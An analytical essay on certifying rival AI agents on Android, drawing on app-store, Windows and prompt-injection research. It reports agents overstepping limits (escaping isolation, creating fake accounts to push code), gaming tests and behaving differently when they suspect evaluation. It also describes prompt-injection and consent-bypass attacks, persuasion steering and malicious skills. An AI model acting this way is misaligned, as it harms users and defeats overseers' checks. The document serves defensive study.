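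### Apple's case against sideloading and Schneier's reply

Apple published *Building a Trusted Ecosystem for Millions of Apps* (2021) in October of that year, while lawmakers in Europe and the United States were considering whether to open the iPhone. The paper argues that outside stores do not vet apps well enough, and that criminals would target users wherever checks were weakest. It adds that even people who wanted to use only the App Store might have to sideload an app that their school or employer required. In one of its examples, from June 2020, criminals set up two fake health ministry websites days after the Canadian government announced a COVID-19 tracing app. The sites offered a fake version of the app that encrypted users' files and demanded a ransom.

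The Canadian case shows a real danger, but Apple's main statistic is weaker evidence. Apple cites studies that found 15 to 47 times more malware infections on Android than on the iPhone. The two systems also differ in how quickly phones get security updates and in what manufacturers preload. In the data from Kotzias and colleagues, two-thirds of Android's unwanted installs came from the official store. If infections followed the same pattern, removing every other source would still leave Android with about 10 to 32 times as many as the iPhone, so sideloading could explain only a minor part of the gap.

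Bruce Schneier, a security expert who teaches at Harvard, replied to Apple's arguments in a January 2022 letter to the US Senate. He called Apple's reasoning self-interested and dishonest. He also argued that app review is only one layer of protection, a point Apple's paper had largely passed over, because the operating system would still confine a sideloaded app to its sandbox. Users who distrusted other sources, he added, could stay with Apple's store.

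Schneier also argued that the official stores approve harmful apps and reject useful ones. Apple and Google had both approved stalkerware, apps that let someone secretly follow a partner's location and messages. Apple had also removed an app that detects whether someone has tampered with a phone's protections, and Google's rules kept out ad blockers. When only one company vets apps, every user is stuck with its mistakes. Schneier proposed letting users choose among several vetting companies, some of which might be stricter than Apple.

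Apple replied in March 2022 that most malware tricks people into installing it rather than breaking through technical protections, according to the American radio station WDEZ. This is a good answer to Schneier's point about the sandbox, because a sandbox cannot stop someone from typing a password into a fake banking app. It is a weaker answer to his point about choice, since a second store with careful reviewers could also spot the fake. The rates for Amazon's and Huawei's stores suggest that competition produces both careful and careless stores.

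The sandbox argument is also weaker when the law opens system functions as well as the app store. Schneier argued in 2022 that sideloading left Apple's control over rogue apps intact, but a mandate to open screen automation directly reduces that control. In its 2026 response on Android, Apple called admitting outside apps "fundamentally different" from opening deep system functions. It correctly added that encryption cannot protect data from a program that can already read it. The sideloading record therefore probably understates the damage a bad agent could do, since many of the unwanted apps in the 2019 data mainly displayed advertisements. But those apps had often faced no review before installation, while the Android order allows certification for screen automation.

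### Fraud inside the official stores

Google blocked 2.36 million apps that violated its policies from Google Play in 2024 and banned more than 158,000 developer accounts, according to *Why you shouldn’t sideload Android apps* (Siew, 2025). These figures reflect how many people try to get bad apps into the store, but don't measure how many succeed. Researchers at the security company Zscaler found 239 malicious apps on Google Play with 42 million downloads between June 2024 and May 2025. Android Authority (2026) argues on similar grounds that Google is "taking aim at the wrong problem" by slowing down sideloading. That may well be right by number of victims, but it doesn't mean sideloading is safer for any one person.

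An honest developer can unknowingly bring malware into an official store. The most widespread malware that Kotzias and colleagues found, called Necro, was on more than 680,000 phones. Other researchers had found it inside CamScanner, a popular document-scanning app on Google Play. CamScanner's developers said the malware had come with an advertising component from another company. The app had a known maker and a valid signature, but neither revealed the malware. Knowing who owns the shopping firm would likewise not reveal what its suppliers had added to its agent.

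Some fraud involves no malware, so a malware scanner cannot detect it. In 2021 The Washington Post examined the 1,000 highest-earning apps in Apple's store and judged nearly 2% of them to be scams, which had taken an estimated $48 million from customers. Some persuaded people that their phone had a virus and then sold them an expensive subscription to fix it. A reviewer could notice this trick, but Apple takes a commission on subscriptions, so it earned money from the scams it missed. This does not prove that Apple tolerated them, but it does mean that a host's financial interest can conflict with its users' safety even when no competitor is involved.

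Outside app stores on the iPhone have so far led to disputes, but there is no malware rate to compare with these figures. AltStore PAL opened in the EU in April 2024 and the Epic Games Store in August. Setapp Mobile announced that it would close in February 2026, which suggests that the business is still small. In February 2025 AltStore PAL began to distribute a pornography app called Hot Tub and advertised it as Apple-approved, because Apple had notarised it. Apple said that it had never approved of such an app and that the app endangered users, especially children. Apple had checked the app's security but not its content, so both were right in a sense. A certified agent could cause the same confusion if people thought a certificate about prompt injection also guaranteed that the agent finds good prices.

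Apple still notarises every app these stores distribute, so evidence from them cannot settle the argument between Apple and Schneier. Europe has been testing competition among stores that share one security check, not the unvetted downloads Apple warned about in 2021. The results are still relevant to agents, because the Android order also lets rivals in while keeping a check on the most sensitive functions.

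### Rivals with deep access to Windows

Windows offers a closer precedent for agents, because Microsoft's rivals got access to the core of the system. Security companies such as Symantec and CrowdStrike have long run part of their software in this core, called the kernel. From there it can start before other programs, watch all of them and resist malware that tries to switch it off. It can also do more damage, because a failure in the kernel stops the whole computer, whereas Windows just closes an ordinary app that fails.

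Microsoft sells security software too, so it competes with the companies it lets in. In 2006 it planned to stop outside products from modifying the kernel in the 64-bit version of Windows Vista. Symantec and McAfee complained that this would disable some of their protections, the European Commission took an interest, and Microsoft agreed to build new interfaces for them. Microsoft went further in December 2009, while settling a competition case with the Commission. In a public undertaking on interoperability, it promised to document any Windows interface its own security products used and make it available to outside security products.

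On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty configuration file. The file referred to a 21st piece of data when CrowdStrike's software supplied only 20, so the software tried to read memory it should not have touched, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then, Microsoft estimated, it had disabled about 8.5 million computers. These were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but the crashes grounded flights and disrupted hospitals. Microsoft had certified CrowdStrike's kernel software, but the certification did not cover configuration files, which CrowdStrike could send out at any time. An agent provider can change the model on its servers just as freely, so an agent's certification has to cover later changes as well as the version tested.

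A Microsoft spokesperson then told The Wall Street Journal that the company could not wall off Windows as Apple does the Mac because of its understanding with the Commission. The Commission replied that Microsoft was free to change its security as long as it followed competition law, and that the company had never raised a security concern with the Commission, before or after the outage.

The wording of the undertaking mostly supports the Commission. It requires Microsoft to share the interfaces that its own security products use, so Microsoft could have moved Defender out of the kernel and offered everyone the same safer interface. Apple began to do this on the Mac in 2019. But Microsoft had reason to hesitate, because a safer interface would have taken years to build and might have been slower or easier for malware to disable. The events of 2006 also suggested that rivals would go to the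 Commission if they lost anything. The undertaking therefore made it harder for Microsoft to close the kernel, but did not forbid it.

Microsoft has since moved in that direction without any change in the law. In November 2024 it announced a programme to make Windows more resilient, and in July 2025 it began giving security companies, including CrowdStrike, early versions of a platform that lets their products run outside the kernel. It also required its security partners to release updates in stages and watch for failures. The same rule would suit agents. If the shopping firm sent each new version to 1% of its 2 million users first, a bad one would reach 20,000 people instead of all of them before anyone could stop it. How rivals receive the new platform will depend largely on whether Microsoft's Defender moves to it too. If Defender keeps kernel privileges that rivals have given up, they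 will have the same complaint as in 2006.

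## How an admitted agent can harm its user

An agent can harm its user even when it is exactly the version that a certifier approved. Suppose the shopping firm's agent spends €200 on things its user didn't want. The agent may have followed an instruction that a stranger planted in a product page. The firm may have set the agent up to favour shops that pay the firm. Or the agent may have made a mistake, or broken a rule to finish the job, without anyone intending it.

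The user gets the same bill in each case, but each problem would have been caught by a different check. Testers can measure an agent's weakness to planted text by attacking it. They can find favouritism by reading the firm's instructions to its model, tracing who pays the firm, or comparing a large number of purchases. They can find blunders and broken rules by setting the agent ordinary tasks and watching what it does when it gets stuck. As Ribera Martínez describes them, the Android order's certification criteria deal mainly with resistance to attack, so an agent could probably meet them and still favour advertisers.

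### Why an honest agent follows a stranger's instructions

Most software keeps instructions and data apart. When someone types a name into a web form, the site's database should store it as text. In an older kind of attack called SQL injection, criminals typed database commands into such forms, and badly written sites ran them. Developers can reliably prevent this by sending the site's command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so the database never runs the text as a command.

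A language model has no such separation. It receives the provider's instructions, the user's request and the contents of a web page as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and predicts which token comes next. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score a CV. If the candidate has hidden a line in the CV telling the model to approve it, that line reaches the model in the same form as the recruiter's request. He thinks there is a good chance that developers will never fix prompt injection as thoroughly as they fixed SQL injection.

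Developers can mark outside text as untrusted, train models to give it less weight, or scan it for hidden instructions. These defences help, but persistent attackers keep getting past them, according to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers from Google, Nvidia, several universities and other organisations. An agent also cannot ignore every instruction it reads, because some are part of its task. If a user asks the shopping agent to buy whatever her partner has requested in a message, the agent has to follow the partner's instructions. A web browser has a similar problem with code from other sites, but it can check which address the code came from. An agent often has no good way to tell who wrote a sentence on a page.

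*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that no defence can prevent every attack on a model that represents instructions and data in the same internal space, unless the design enforces a separation. A certifier therefore can't sensibly require agents built on models without that separation to block every attack, and should be suspicious of a provider that promises they will. The proof doesn't show how often attacks succeed, however, and a defence that failed once in a million attacks might be good enough for an agent that buys groceries.

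### A competition to hijack 13 models

The best public measurements come from a contest that the security company Gray Swan ran with AI developers and the British and American governments' AI institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes. The organisers wrote 41 scenarios in which an agent was working on an ordinary task and the contestant controlled one piece of outside text it would read, such as an email, a file or part of a web page. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took a specified harmful action and its final answer gave the user no hint of it. In one scenario, an agent checking for urgent emails marked one about a contract deadline as read and left it out of its summary.

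Contestants succeeded in 8,648 of about 272,000 attempts, or 3.2%. All 13 models failed at least some of the time, with failure rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. General ability was a poor guide to these rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on a hard science test, but Kimi K2's failure rate was only 4.8%. A certifier therefore can't assume that a more capable model is safer.

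Eight of the scenarios resembled screen automation, with agents reading screenshots and controlling a mouse and keyboard. Attacks in these scenarios succeeded 3.1% of the time overall, with rates ranging from 1.1% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 16.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For both models, operating a screen was riskier than calling tools directly. The Android order opens both routes, and a provider that passed a test on one might do much worse on the other.

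These percentages don't measure how often criminals hijack agents on the open web. Contestants could see the whole conversation before the attack and knew which action they had to trigger, while a real attacker usually has to guess. But even a low rate can mean a lot of harm. If one in 1,000 of the shopping firm's ten million daily tasks ran into planted text that worked as often as the average attempt in the contest, the agent would take the harmful action 50 times a day at a rate of 0.5% and 850 times a day at 8.5%.

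The rate also depends on the attacker. On a different Gray Swan benchmark, made up of selected, very strong attacks, Claude Opus 4.5 failed 4.7% of the time when the attacker had one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The same model's rate was 0.5% in a contest open to anyone. A user would learn very little from a certificate that gave any of these rates without describing the attacks.

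Newer models resist prompt injection better than older ones. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its Mythos 5 model had achieved the best result yet on a Gray Swan benchmark for such attacks, and it later described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model so far on an external benchmark. But PromptArmor, which sells AI security, reports in *FrontierBreach* that its attacks have worked on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

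A small provider might not use the model that best resists attacks. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks from the contest against every model. 2.5% worked on Claude Opus 4.5, while 53% worked on Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run. If the shopping firm chose an open model to save money, that choice could affect its users' safety more than anything else it did.

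Sellers can also influence an agent without giving it instructions. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which changing prices, ratings, product order and short persuasive texts caused large, predictable shifts in what shopping agents chose. Sellers can also write pages that lead AI search assistants to promote their products and discredit competitors'. Much of this resembles ordinary marketing, so a filter for planted commands would probably let it through. It could also leave sellers worse off, because recommendation rates fall for all products as more sellers do it.

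### Google's own agent had the same weakness

In 2025 a researcher at the security company SafeBreach hijacked Gemini by sending messages to a phone. SafeBreach's *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026) explains that the attack worked when the user asked Gemini to read out notifications, so the attacker only needed an app that could trigger one, such as WhatsApp or text messaging. In demonstrations, the researcher opened smart windows, started a video call that streamed from the victim's phone, and stored a false fact in Gemini's long-term memory. He also had Gemini announce fake messages that appeared to come from people the victim knew.

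Google had already strengthened Gemini after earlier SafeBreach attacks that used calendar invitations. One of the new defences appeared to check whether the user had agreed to an action. The researcher got around it by making Gemini treat the user's reply to a harmless question as consent to something else. SafeBreach reported the problem to Google in August 2025, and Google confirmed in November that the problem had been dealt with. TechRepublic's *Malicious WhatsApp, Slack Alerts Could Have Exposed Millions of Android Users* adds that the researchers found no evidence that anyone had used the attack.

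The episode weakens any claim that prompt injection is mainly a problem with outside agents. A strict test in the summer of 2025 might well have kept Gemini off Android, which is a good reason to hold Gemini to the same test as its rivals. Google can fairly reply that it fixed the flaw within three months, and that a firm with two engineers might not have. The attack also shows that asking the user to approve each sensitive action has limits, because the request for approval may come from a hijacked agent.

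### Agents that work for the seller

A provider has a motive to steer its users when businesses pay it for sales, as Meta plans with Muse. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested how well such steering could work. They asked 2,012 American e-book readers to pick a book from a catalogue of about 5,500, a fifth of which were randomly marked as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored books higher, and others talked to a chatbot running one of five leading models.

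| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% |

If people had chosen at random, about 20% of their picks would have been sponsored books. Moving those books up the search page had almost no effect on that share, while persuasion roughly tripled it. The labels and the warning made no statistically significant difference. Fewer than one in four people who talked to the persuading chatbot without labels noticed any bias, and only about one in seven did when the chatbot hid its aim.

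The chatbots seldom lied, so a certifier who checked their statements for falsehoods would find little. They praised the sponsored books, but their success was most closely associated with adding warnings about the other books and describing those books flatly. The models promoted the sponsored books because the researchers told them to, so the experiment shows what a dishonest provider could achieve but doesn't measure how common such providers are. The books cost $10 or less, and people may be harder to sway on a more expensive purchase, such as a television. However, participants made the final choice themselves, while an agent with a saved card may make it for the user.

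An agent can also steer its user by choosing what to ask. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) simulated 40 shopping decisions in which an AI model picked a product after the shopper answered a question. The model picked the sponsored product 40% of the time after a neutral question and 70% of the time after one aimed at the provider's commercial goal. The change made the choice worse in 12 cases and better in none, yet every purchase stayed within the shopper's budget. The shoppers were simulated, so the percentages may differ for real people. An auditor who looked only at real shoppers' receipts would still have difficulty detecting the steering, because the products would be affordable and match the shoppers' answers.

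### Malicious add-ons in agent marketplaces

Agent marketplaces offer evidence of what dishonest developers do in practice. OpenClaw, an AI agent, lets users install add-ons called skills from a marketplace, ClawHub. A skill is a folder of written instructions for the agent, often with code. Skills can use whatever access the agent has, so a malicious skill can make an honest provider's agent harm its user.

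Criminals began publishing malicious skills for OpenClaw within weeks of its release. By 5 February 2026, security researchers had traced at least 1,184 of them to twelve accounts, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026). Many stole passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and the keys people use to log in to other computers. Publishing a skill was free and required only an instruction file and an account more than a week old.

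Three research teams have since searched whole registries and confirmed suspicious skills by hand. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covered two community registries, *MalSkills* (2026) covered seven, and *From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covered only ClawHub.

| Registries | Skills examined | Confirmed malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
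| Two community registries, January 2026 | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16% |
| Seven registries, by March 2026 | about 150,000 | 400 | 0.27% |
| ClawHub, 20 April 2026 | 66,157 | 627 | 0.95% |

The teams used different detection methods, so the shares are only roughly comparable. Each team could also confirm only what its tools had flagged. An early audit of ClawHub by the company Koi Security found a far higher share, 341 of 2,857 skills, or 12%. All these figures count skills rather than installations, so they don't show how many people were harmed.

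A few publishers were responsible for most of the malicious skills. Zhao and colleagues traced 88% of those on ClawHub to two accounts, and Liu and colleagues traced over half of the ones they found to a single actor. Removing two accounts eliminated most of the malicious skills, but on a marketplace that accepts any account older than a week, the same people can soon come back. This makes a good case for identity checks like the one Google is introducing on Android. Registries do remove what researchers report. By mid-July, only 23 of the 627 skills were still identifiable on ClawHub, all labelled malicious or suspicious.

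Scanning has not kept malicious skills out of the marketplaces. *MalSkills* found 262 previously undisclosed malicious skills in three registries, including ClawHub, that advertise security checks. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found five more on ClawHub between February and May 2026, after the marketplace had introduced two scanners. ClawHub's operators deleted all five after Unit 42 reported them.

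Two of those five skills contained schemes that depended on an agent. One posed as a financial adviser for users in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. Before every answer, it had the agent download a list of about 60 products from the publisher's website and recommend them through links that could earn the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the list at any time. The other skill had agents pool their users' cryptocurrency in the publisher's wallet. The publisher could buy a new token cheaply, let the agents' activity make it look popular, and sell to outsiders at a higher price, so some of the victims would be people who had never installed the skill.

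A certifier who approves the shopping agent will have to decide whether the certificate covers add-ons. If the firm opened its own add-on marketplace a month later, anyone who published there could use the firm's screen access.

### Damage without an attacker or a dishonest provider

Agents also misjudge what people want. *A Cue's Hidden Price* cites a benchmark built from 31,865 real online shopping sessions, in which models tried to predict each shopper's next action. The best model using prompting alone was right about 12% of the time, and the models tended to buy more than the people had. This result has little bearing on an agent working from a clear list, which doesn't need to guess. It matters more for the unprompted suggestions that Android will let rivals make, and for any agent allowed to act on its own suggestions.

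Misconduct is harder to anticipate than error because the agent may be working competently towards its goal. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test of their hacking skills. OpenAI had reduced the models' own safeguards for the test. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recounts that the agents escaped their isolation through infrastructure they shared and compromised systems at both companies. The paper argues that developers should treat the model inside an agent as a possible attacker of the system that confines it. That system should block a prohibited action whether the cause is outside manipulation, model error or goals that differ from the user's.

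The incident shows that agents may treat a barrier as one more problem to solve. It is a poor guide to how often consumer agents will misbehave, because a shopping agent has no reason to hack anyone and its provider would presumably leave the safeguards on. But a shop might limit each customer to two discounted televisions, and an agent told to buy four could open a second account in its user's name. The user would be held responsible, even though the agent had done what they asked, without any planted text or bad intent at the provider.

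### Why app review does not carry over

An app reviewer examines a file that stays the same until the developer submits a new one. An agent's file may do little more than connect the phone to a model on the provider's servers. The provider can replace the model or rewrite its instructions without changing the app. Google repaired Gemini's notification flaw this way, with changes on its servers, TechRepublic reports. The shopping firm could use the same method to start favouring paying shops the day after certification. Epic had to hide a payment system in Fortnite to get a similar effect, but an agent provider would not need to hide anything, because changing the model is routine maintenance.

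An agent may also respond to identical requests with different actions, because language models usually pick each token partly at random. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed, although at least half still worked on the Claude and GPT models. A reviewer who sees an attack fail once has therefore learned little and needs many runs to estimate the risk.

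Even a reviewer with plenty of time can't know what the agent will read. An attacker can write the text that hijacks the agent long after the review, and put it on a page or in a message. An agent that behaved perfectly on 1,000 product pages may still fail on the next one.

App reviewers also compare an app's permissions with its purpose, which is how they notice a torch app that asks for the user's contacts. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that Android's permissions suit apps that perform a fixed set of tasks, whereas an agent's task changes with every request. The shopping agent doesn't need the contact list to buy oat milk, but it does need it to send a birthday present to the user's sister. Refusing the permission would prevent the second task, and granting it permanently would expose the contacts during the first.

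Written instructions are also hard to review, because a reviewer may have to read them together with the code they run to see the harm. Zhao and colleagues describe a skill for editing presentations that told the agent always to run a backup script at the end. The instruction sounded sensible, and many honest programs upload files, but this script sent the presentation to a stranger's server. Liu and colleagues also had to sort through many false alarms. Their automated search flagged 4,287 skills as suspicious, and they confirmed 157 after running all the flagged skills in isolation and reviewing the worst by hand.

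App-style scanning is still worth having. *MalSkillBench* (2026) concludes that most of the 703 malicious skills it analysed from ClawHub were familiar attacks on software distribution in a new setting. Many came from a few large campaigns with the same pattern, which a scanner can learn to recognise. But a scanner would not detect an agent that harms its user by asking a slanted question.

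## Testing an agent before it is admitted

Scanning an agent's code reveals little about how it shops, so a certifier has to give it tasks and watch what it does. The Android order requires agents to be "adequately hardened" but leaves the tasks, the number of runs and the pass mark to the certification terms, which Google must draft by February 2027. Google can borrow some criteria from existing standards, but they contain little guidance on how many runs to require or where to set the pass mark.

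### What existing standards require

ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025), the nearest thing to an official European benchmark, sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. Its 13 principles run from design to disposal. It separates requirements ("shall") from recommendations ("should"), and several of the points that matter most for agents are only recommendations.

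| Required | Only recommended |
|---|---|
| Test the system's security before release | Use independent security testers |
| Give the system only the permissions it needs | Treat a major update as a new model and test it again |
| Log what the system and its users do | Analyse the logs for unexpected behaviour |
| Have a plan for handling incidents | Help users during and after an incident |

The shopping firm could therefore meet the testing requirement by checking its own agent once. The standard requires systems to withstand attacks but doesn't specify how many or how strong. It mentions indirect prompt injection in its introduction but never discusses agents that operate other software. Kleidermacher and Liderman fairly complain that it is too general for agents, although a baseline for every kind of AI system could hardly include a pass mark for shopping agents. ETSI may be starting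 to fill the gap, since it scheduled a talk on the standard as a baseline for "addressing agentic AI" at its October security conference (ETSI, 2026).

In December 2025, OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software weaknesses, published a list of the top ten risks for agentic applications. The list includes hijacked goals, misused tools and poisoned memory. It is a useful checklist for designing tests, but it doesn't set an acceptable failure rate. AIUC-1, a private standard from a company that works on insurance for AI agents, is closer to a certification scheme because it calls for repeated outside testing. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology began an initiative on agent standards in early 2026, starting by asking industry how to secure agents.

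### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose a certifier gives the shopping agent a varied set of realistic tasks and counts a run as a failure if the agent orders something the user didn't ask for. If the agent completes every task without a failure, its true failure rate could be zero, or it could be high enough to matter and the tests missed it by chance.

If an agent fails each task with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that it passes all n tasks is (1 − p)ⁿ. After a clean record, the certifier can rule out any p that would make this chance less than 5%, the usual cut-off. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so the highest failure rate the certifier can't rule out is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

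| Clean runs | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Failures a day at that rate, in 10 million tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 10 |

The last column shows upper limits, and the actual figures may be lower. Still, an agent that passes 3,000 tasks without a mistake could go on to make 10,000 bad orders a day.

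The order gives the certifier four weeks, which is plenty of time to complete 3,000 runs. If each takes five minutes, 20 virtual phones would finish in about half a day. Judging the runs could take longer, since a person who spent three minutes on each would need 150 hours, or nearly four weeks of full-time work.

An automated judge would be faster but would miss some failures. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses a language model to look for cheating in its tests and treats the counts as lower bounds. NIST, the American standards institute, had people confirm every case of cheating that its tool found, but warns that the tool may have overlooked others. If a judge misses one failure in five, the certifier needs 3,750 apparently clean runs to get the assurance that 3,000 would give with a judge that misses none. A judge can detect wrong groceries fairly easily by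 comparing the basket with the list, but would find it much harder to spot a private message that the agent sent to a server along the way.

A rule that allows no failures would also reject many good agents. An agent that fails once in 10,000 tasks has a tenth of the failure rate that the 0.1% limit allows, but it has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3,000 tasks. If the certifier ran about 4,750 tasks and allowed one failure, it could rule out the same 0.1% rate, and this agent would pass 92% of the time. The extra tasks would take a few hours, while a wrongful refusal might delay the shopping firm by months.

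These calculations assume that the tasks resemble real use and differ from each other. A certifier who ran 30 shopping lists 100 times each would learn a lot about how the agent handles those lists, but much less about how it would handle a new one. The calculations also treat all failures alike. Ordering twelve cartons of oat milk instead of two is a nuisance, but paying a fraudster could cost someone their savings. Showing that the worse failure happens less than once in a million tasks would take 3 million runs without one, or about 17 months on the same 20 phones. More phones would shorten the test, but for the gravest harms it makes more sense to block the action than to try to prove that the agent will never attempt it.

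### Comparing a rival with the host's agent

A certifier that applies the parity rule has to compare the shopping agent with Gemini. The certifier can find a difference when the two agents are equally good, or miss a difference that exists. Researchers commonly accept a 5% chance of the first error and a 20% chance of the second. They call this a test at the 5% level with 80% power.

Suppose the true failure rates are 1% for Gemini and 2% for the shopping agent. If each does n tasks, the measured gap will vary around the true gap of one percentage point with a standard deviation of √((0.01 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.98)/n), or √(0.0295/n). To keep both errors within their limits, the true gap has to be about 2.8 standard deviations, 1.96 to limit false alarms plus 0.84 to limit misses. Solving 0.01 = 2.8 × √(0.0295/n) gives about 2,300 runs for each agent. The certifier would then expect about 23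 failures from Gemini and 46 from the shopping agent.

This also fits easily into four weeks, but the number of runs rises quickly as the gap narrows. To tell a 1.1% failure rate from 1%, the certifier would need about 163,000 runs per agent, even though the difference would mean 10,000 more failures a day. Safer agents are also harder to compare. Telling 0.2% from 0.1% takes about 23,500 runs per agent.

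With too few runs, a rival's admission depends on how the certifier treats inconclusive results. If the certifier does 200 runs per agent and refuses a rival only when the rival scores worse than Gemini by a statistically significant margin, it will admit an agent twice as bad as Gemini about nine times in ten. If it refuses any rival that scores worse than Gemini, it will refuse an equally good one almost half the time. Google would have reason to prefer the second rule because it keeps out more rivals.

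A fairer approach would be to make the rival prove that it is no more than a set margin worse. If the margin is one percentage point and both agents actually fail 1% of tasks, the rival would have an 80% chance of proving this with about 1,200 runs of each agent. The margin is a judgement about acceptable risk, so the certification terms should state it before anyone applies.

### Attackers do not choose at random

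The rule of three applies to tasks that arrive at random, but an attacker searches for one that makes the agent fail. Suppose only one in 100,000 wordings of a planted text fools the shopping agent. A certifier who tries 3,000 random wordings has about a 3% chance of finding it. An attacker who finds it can paste it into thousands of product pages.

Experience with skilled attackers supports the concern. In the 2026 competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, successful attacks on each model rose roughly in line with attempts, so the contestants showed no sign of running out of ideas. Some strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several families of models. Dziemian and colleagues also cite earlier work in which adaptive attacks, which respond to the defence they meet, easily got past defences whose reported failure rate was zero. A contest in spring 2025 produced 62,000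 successes in 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, according to Gray Swan (2025). The Decoder reported that every system tested broke its own security rules.

A certificate should therefore state how hard the testers tried. "No successful attack" could mean that one engineer tried for an afternoon or that 20 experts tried for a month. The terms could require, for example, that a team of specialists be unable to make the agent spend money without permission, given two weeks and full knowledge of its tools. Such a test would still have limits. Contestants in the 2026 competition had only one turn to mislead the agent, so the results don't cover attacks that build up over a long conversation.

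Contests are cheap for the number of attacks they produce. The 2025 contest paid $171,800 in prizes, less than ten cents per attempt, excluding the cost of running it. The two main rounds of the 2026 competition took two weeks, and contestants attacked 13 models without knowing which was which. A certifier could enter several applicants and Gemini in the same contest, which would spread the cost and allow a comparison under equal conditions. It couldn't organise a contest for every application, so a smaller expert team would need to test agents submitted between contests.

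Testers also have to keep their attacks secret, because a provider that knows them can train its agent to pass. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests on leading models, keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. To reconcile secrecy with the order's demand for transparent criteria, the certifier can publish the method, the pass mark and some sample tasks while withholding the rest. Dziemian and colleagues similarly released their test software without most of the attacks. A firm that fails should see recordings of its failed runs so that it can contest them, and the certifier can then retire the attacks they show.

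The tests must also be kept secret from Google's own agent developers. If Google wrote the tests and its Gemini team could practise on them, Gemini's results would set an artificially high standard for other agents.

### Tests that the agent or its provider recognises

In July 2026 UK AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise that required it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s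 incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. A month earlier the same model had achieved the best result yet on a benchmark of resistance to prompt injection, so an agent that resists strangers' instructions can still behave badly on its own.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. The researchers advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of a problem even if the model thought nothing was real. By that standard, the shopping firm could not dismiss a fraudulent order by showing that its agent had thought the shop was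 fake.

Good behaviour is harder to interpret. *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (XenoSpectrum, 2026) reports that newer models did better than Mythos 5, but that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether this is due to better training or awareness of being evaluated. A certifier would have the same difficulty with 3,000 clean runs. If the agent behaves more carefully when it suspects a test, those runs are weak evidence of how it will behave in ordinary use.

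The certifier can make the agent less likely to suspect a test by using real shopping apps, ordinary names, lists that real customers have agreed to share, and payment cards with low limits. It can also compare runs in which the model's reasoning mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't. This requires access to the reasoning, which leading providers typically do not show to users, according to Dziemian and colleagues. The best check is probably to compare the test results with results from a sample of real tasks after admission. If the agent failed 0.1% of test tasks and 1% of real ones, either the test was too easy or the agent recognised it.

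The provider may recognise the test too. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected an emissions test and cut pollution only during the test. An agent provider could do the same more easily, because its servers handle every request and could send those from the certifier's accounts to a slower, more careful model. Certifiers should therefore run some tests through accounts they open as ordinary customers, from addresses the provider can't link to them.

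### What an update does to the result

A test result applies only to the version tested, and the shopping firm might not control when its model changes, because small providers often rent their models from larger companies. ETSI recommends, but doesn't require, that developers offer previews and numbered versions so that companies further down the supply chain can respond to such changes.

Editing an agent's instructions can matter as much as replacing its model. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. Detailed rules against cheating and a warning that cheating would mean automatic failure cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. But four models cheated more after instructions meant to stop them, and some of the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the test system. A provider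 can't assume that adding a sensible rule will make its agent safer, and a certifier has to test the agent with the exact instructions that customers will get.

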